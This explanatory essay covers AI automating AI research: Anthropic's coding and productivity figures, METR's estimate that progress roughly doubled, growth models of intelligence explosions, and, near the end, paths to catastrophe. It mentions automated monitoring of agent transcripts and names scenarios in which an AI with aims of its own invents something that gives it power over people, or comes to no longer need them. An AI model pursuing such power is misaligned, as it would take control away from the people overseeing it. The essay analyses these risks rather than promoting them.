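AI can already train small models. In an experiment by Conitzer, an AI given a single prompt trained a small language model. This is much easier than training a frontier model, because there is plenty of published code for small models and mistakes are inexpensive.

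### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer.

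Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. An agent might write ten lines where a person would write four. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

Researchers do more than write code, so eight times as much equally good code would produce less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate the gain and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

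Suppose, for example, that research output equals the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else a researcher does. Multiplying the amount of code by eight, with nothing else changed, would then multiply research output by √8, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

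In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

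Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the second trial's results. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

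The best-designed experiment is badly out of date, and the newer figures depend on counting lines of code or asking people. The refusals suggest that programmers now find AI useful, although the people in the first trial may have found it useful too.

People at Anthropic cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before anyone merges it. In a test on old changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on the Claude website.

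### Running experiments and choosing the next one

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives some code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

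This does not mean that Claude could train a real model 52 times faster. Anthropic explains that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It is more informative to compare different models on the same code, or to compare them with a person. However, a person given a month instead of a day might get well past a fourfold speedup. The exercise also suits AI unusually well, because a clock and some automatic checks are enough to tell whether a change has helped.

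Claude has also improved at open-ended tasks. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without the user correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the one that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

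Testing whether AI can choose a good research direction is harder, because there are no established correct answers to check against. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

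Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a fair comparison, because it had selected moments when the researcher could have done better. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

The first set of moments favours the models and the second favours the researchers, so neither shows which has better judgement in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same 129 moments. But it amounts to only about 17 cases, and the judge came from the same family as the models it assessed. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal".

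Agents have also designed all the experiments in an AI safety project, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

Anthropic argues that AI could drive a lot of progress without acquiring good research judgement. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, work that agents do well. This is plausible, but a team that can run ten times as many experiments still has to decide which ones to run. Anthropic reports that its staff already produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

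### An index of automation

Figures for code and for selected tasks leave out much of what a company does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving for cars. At AL0, AI plays no part. The next levels cover work in which AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works with no human involvement.

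IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the index:

1. It drew a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, chat messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks.
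4. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned the levels.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. A rater that works from records may give AI too much credit, because an agent's work is recorded in detail and an idea a researcher has on the way home is not. But the same bias would presumably have raised the February figure too, so it can't easily account for the whole increase.

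The levels may make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude was almost able to lead many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement could have enabled it to lead all of them within a few months. Tasks also differ in importance, so Claude could lead the most routine quarter of the work while people made every decision that shaped the next model.

Anthropic also found that AI and other software do most of the monitoring of its agents. Each week, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

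Going from leading a quarter of the work to doing all of it would be a large step, but some people at Anthropic expect it soon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

### Is Anthropic making progress faster?

Bottlenecks could keep this automation from speeding up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore examined the pace of progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment for this work,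 but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

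The answer depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its models' earlier scores, making their recent rise look too steep, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models, so that benchmarks understate their progress. Overall, METR thinks the rate has roughly doubled but would not be surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3.

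Results for newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal results are hard to reconcile with that argument.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. Combined with the estimate of 1.9, this would mean that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

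So far AI seems to help build its successors mainly by making people faster. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

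### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

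Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers remained very uncertain.

METR depends on companies for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed both facts, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

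Anthropic has reasons to appear fast. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and some readers had already seen salesmanship in its June article. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing" in the article along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". But METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which suggests that the company was not simply exaggerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

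### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that compute. Researchers' ideas improve only the efficiency. Suppose that each used to add one unit of progress a year. To get four units instead of two while compute still adds one, efficiency has to add three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.
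2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes a growing amount of labour just to keep the new pace. After months of faster progress, Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast.

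A tenfold speedup is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because output grows more slowly than team size.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because Anthropic thought its staff's earlier estimate of four times was too high. The result also depends heavily on how much progress is assumed to have sped up already. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, efficiency has to add only 1.8 units in the example above, and the second step gives a labour speedup of about three times.

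### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR's figures for Anthropic mostly concern well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on other kinds of tasks as well.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because METR was running out of long enough tasks.

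The November study added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

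The way companies train models partly explains this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. This difficulty still gives some support to Salvaggio's doubt about whether good signals exist for the less measurable parts of research, though Claude's progress on open-ended coding tasks suggests that models' weakness in this area is shrinking.

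The tasks AI can complete also seem to be shorter in real companies than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that forecasters estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's tests would predict.

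Work inside a company is messier than a test, so we should expect some gap, but one this large is a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent. It is weaker evidence against the acceleration at Anthropic, because a researcher who can reliably hand over a hundred one-hour jobs may finish a project much sooner, even if no agent could do the project alone.

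Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that benchmarks might not reflect how far automation had gone. They proposed also tracking automation's wider effects, such as whether it speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research and whether people's ability to oversee the work keeps pace. AI companies alone hold most of the data this requires. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by those companies.

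METR's weeks inside Anthropic were an improvement, but the company still set the terms. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the visit.

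## Would each generation of AI arrive faster than the last?

METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. This is not yet an intelligence explosion, in which each speedup would have to bring about the next. A single speedup could leave progress at a faster but steady pace. Better AI speeds up AI research, but ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

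### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's formula

Good assumed that each machine's gains would lead to more. In 2010 Chalmers made this assumption explicit as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a designer's skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion to its intelligence. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If the generations come quickly enough, the result is an intelligence explosion.

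In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) finds little support for the claim that each generation of AI would arrive faster than the last. Chalmers's main evidence was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines, so intelligence and design ability need not rise together. Both objections seem right, since one early success can't show that returns stay high over many generations.

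Bostrom's formula from 2014 leaves room for ideas to get harder:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, so an hour of a brilliant researcher's time counts for more than an hour of a mediocre one's. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 20, the system gains five points a month.

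Once the AI does the research, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If both double together and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. In Thorstad's account of this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

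Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became about eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by using vastly more labour and money. That history suggests rising recalcitrance.

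### A growth model with the number of chips held fixed

Economists who study innovation use a similar formula, which makes the contest between effort and difficulty easier to see. Let *A* be the capability of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. Then:

percentage growth of *A* is proportional to (research effort)^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

The number *a* measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. But *a* may be less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of the software's capability halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

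Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^*a*, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^*b*. Each doubling of capability therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*a* − *b*).

The table shows how many months successive doublings take if *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

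| Value of *a* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3 |

Small differences in *a* lead to very different outcomes. At 0.7, progress gradually slows even though AI does all the research. At 1.2, it accelerates so much that an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then, as software approaches the limits of what its chips can do.

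Economists call the ratio *a*/*b* the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Full automation might also begin with a sudden jump in the size of the research workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that fills a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

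### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, reported by Chan and colleagues, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates.

Averaged over the three areas, *a* is 1.40 and *b* is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They base this on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that software improvements make training about six times as efficient each year. On these figures, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

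These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for *r* are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with a fizzle. The average value of *a* is also suspiciously high. Models of this kind usually assume that *a* is at most 1, since doubling the number of researchers should at most double their output.

One possible explanation is that companies added chips as well as researchers during the years the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from the chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Other errors could make *r* too low. For example, most estimates ignore improvements to models after their main training.

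The model also treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

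An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If capability improves without efficiency, AI can take on more and more tasks, but the same chips have to be split among them, so it does less of each.

An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The odds are near even mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving; existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

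### What the remaining human work does to the pace

Even if AI never does all the research, it might do enough to speed up the whole a great deal. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the whole job would be only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

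Such bottlenecks are one of Thorstad's central objections to an explosion, since one part that resists improvement is enough to hold back the rest. But the 20% of the work that AI can't do could shrink. If AI did 95% of the work instead of 80%, with the same tenfold speedup, the whole process would run 6.9 times as fast as it would without AI. Keeping the share at 80% and making AI a hundred times faster gives only 4.8. So the tasks that AI still can't do are a better guide to the future pace than its speed at the tasks it can.

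Amdahl's law also assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less effort, researchers can do more of it, for example by testing an idea they would once have only discussed. Kwa accounts for this in estimating that an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies about 2.8 times as much research per person.

Suppose instead that research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even instant coding would then free only enough time to double both, so code could not increase eightfold unless much of the new code did little for research. Kwa therefore concludes that coding and other work can partly replace each other, and finds that the estimate stays close to 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how much they can. The estimate is more sensitive to whether AI pads its code. If AI writes twice as many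 lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the estimate falls to √4, or 2.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works in the opposite direction to Cotra, from the speed of a company's researchers to the pace of AI progress:

1. Suppose AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
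2. Redwood raises this to the power 0.55 to allow for the limited number of chips. Research then goes about 2.15 times as fast.
3. Better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. Only the two-thirds speeds up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

By the same calculation, employees would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Kwa's figure of 2.8 would raise the pace by about half. Redwood is unsure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold labour speedup would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast if the exponent were 0.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it were 0.7.

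These conversions give the pace at one moment and don't account for ideas getting harder to find. A company could go through all three steps, double its pace and then accelerate no further.

### The dispute over compute

Even if AI could supply unlimited thinking, researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to find out how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). They got opposite answers from two models of the same data.

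In their main model, thinking and computing power can easily substitute for each other. A team that thinks harder can run fewer or better experiments, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. If this year's AI model is ten times the size of last year's, researchers might learn little about it from a test that was convincing on the smaller one. Under this assumption, extra thinking is almost useless without extra chips.

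Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But some improvements work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods made the main phase of training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. If companies stopped building larger models, some of the gains from new ideas might never appear.

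Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain from better software. That estimate can't settle the dispute, because companies were also adding chips, and some of the gain may have depended on larger models or more experiments.

Experiments can take far more computing power than training the models a company releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Testing whether software could keep improving without more chips would require a company to hold its number of chips fixed, which no leading company has had reason to do.

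AI companies can spend their growing income on more chips, so the number of chips would not stay fixed for long. This second loop is slower, because factories and power stations take years to build.

### Sooner, or just bigger?

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but companies train one model after another. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the effect of this difference in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to the next the "generation time".

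Suppose every generation takes six months. The first doubles AI's capability, the next multiplies it by four and the one after that by eight. Progress accelerates, but each generation takes as long to arrive as the last. Ord shows that capability can grow faster than any exponential curve in this way, but can never reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the improvements become. Doing so would require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

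Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten this time by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again, or by finding faster training methods, but nobody knows how far this can go. So even if AI progress accelerates, the improvements between models might get larger rather than more frequent. Larger improvements could be harder to handle, because each new system would differ more from the one people had learned to manage.

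### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same kind of combined benchmark score that METR used. Their argument goes as follows:

1. One more point on the index takes about 15% more efficient software.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so 15% more efficient software takes about 15% more research effort.
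3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if one more point makes research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than the older one did.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each index point has raised productivity so far. They used Anthropic's survey, in which staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and assumed that AI had given no benefit in early 2025. The index rose 16 points between early 2025 and the survey, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

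However, the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve. The threshold is also uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that software efficiency has been growing sixfold a year. If so, and if nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, and the same evidence would put the loop almost exactly at the point where it sustains itself.

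Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and cites a model from the institute with which Cunningham and colleagues are affiliated. Against Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold, this would mean that each point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive, for a total gain of roughly 27% to 60% over 16 points. Such a low figure is not absurd, since Redwood guessed, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast.

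Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. This is a serious possibility. If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, companies could automate a great deal of research and still improve their models at the same rate as before.

Naam also argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic, published in November, have weakened that argument considerably, although a doubled pace is still far from a runaway one. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

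The gains could also be real but temporary. AI is best at improving things that a computer can measure, such as the speed of a piece of code. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if such code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, its speed can at most double. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise expects a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

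### Is an explosion too extraordinary to expect?

Thorstad's most general objection is that sustained acceleration is very unusual, so people who predict it need unusually strong evidence. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and calculated from it that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve had matched past growth well, but then birth rates fell.

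Research has slowed in many fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad doubts that AI systems doing research would escape this pattern, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in who works on them.

However, the growth model already includes this difficulty as *b*. Falling productivity rules out an explosion only if the research workforce grows too slowly to make up for it. Drug companies could not double their scientists every time they discovered a drug, whereas an AI company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The history of drugs and computer chips is good evidence that *b* is above zero, but the model's prediction depends on whether *b* is larger than *a*.

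Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This is a strong objection to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. It has less force against the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which already assumes that multiplying software efficiency by a given factor adds only a fixed number of points. They need to know how much each point speeds up research, because a steady rise in points could still make research accelerate if each point sped it up enough.

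The outcome Thorstad disputes is also extreme, a machine perhaps hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. A much smaller increase would still matter. In the example with *r* above 1, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and the economy or the law would struggle to keep up even if the acceleration ended there. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on an explosion.

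### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) question whether intelligence is the right thing to measure. They distinguish it from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artefacts. Human intelligence has barely changed over recorded history, but techne has improved enormously. An engineer with a computer, a library and a factory can do things that an equally clever person in ancient Rome could not.

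Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. A machine overtaking humans in techne would therefore have further to go from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable, so the transition would probably be prolonged, not explosive. Human organisations might keep control throughout, and Jebari and Lundborg recommend working on ways to do so.

A wide range of techne takes a long time to cross only if the AI moves slowly, and a software agent can acquire some kinds of techne very quickly. It can use almost any existing program, and a tool made by one agent can be available to a million copies of that agent within minutes. Factories and laboratories can't be copied this way. The argument for a slow crossing is therefore stronger for AI's power over the physical world than for AI research, which takes place mostly on computers that AI companies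 already own.

### Where the experts agreed and differed

In July 2025 CSET brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half to discuss the automation of AI research. They broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau well short of it.

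CSET found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the research and makes it ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as productive. Bottlenecks appear but don't last.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more of the research, but each improvement leads to less than the one before.
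- Under Amdahl's law, some tasks resist automation and set the pace for everything else.
- In an "expanding pie", AI progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

New evidence may not settle whether AI progress will explode or plateau, because each side can explain away the other's findings. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected a plateau could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates another task, people who expect an explosion see one fewer obstacle, while those who expect a plateau suspect the task was one of the easy ones.

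Forecasters were also divided, though most were doubtful. In a METR study published the month after the workshop, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it at 8%. Both groups answered before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

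Participants at CSET's workshop also disagreed about how much an explosion inside AI companies would change the outside world. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at almost everything else. Others expected such an AI to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could run a business or develop a drug. In that case, governments would have some time to respond between the automation of AI research and its largest effects outside the companies.

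## How could things invented by AI lead to catastrophe?

An invention can do great harm whether or not AI progress ever explodes. One dangerous design could be enough if someone builds it and nobody can undo the damage. This could happen in four ways:

- People use AI to develop dangerous technologies sooner, or many more people become able to develop them.
- An AI system with aims of its own invents something that gives it power over people.
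- AI-designed products come into wide use and then fail in ways that nobody understood beforehand.
- AI systems build and run their own factories and power stations, and no longer need people.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of catastrophe: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people stayed alive and even prosperous. They warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the next. For example, someone who shows that AI could help to make a terrible weapon still has to explain why anyone would use it, why nobody would stop them and why the survivors could not rebuild.

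### Dangerous technologies, sooner and in more hands

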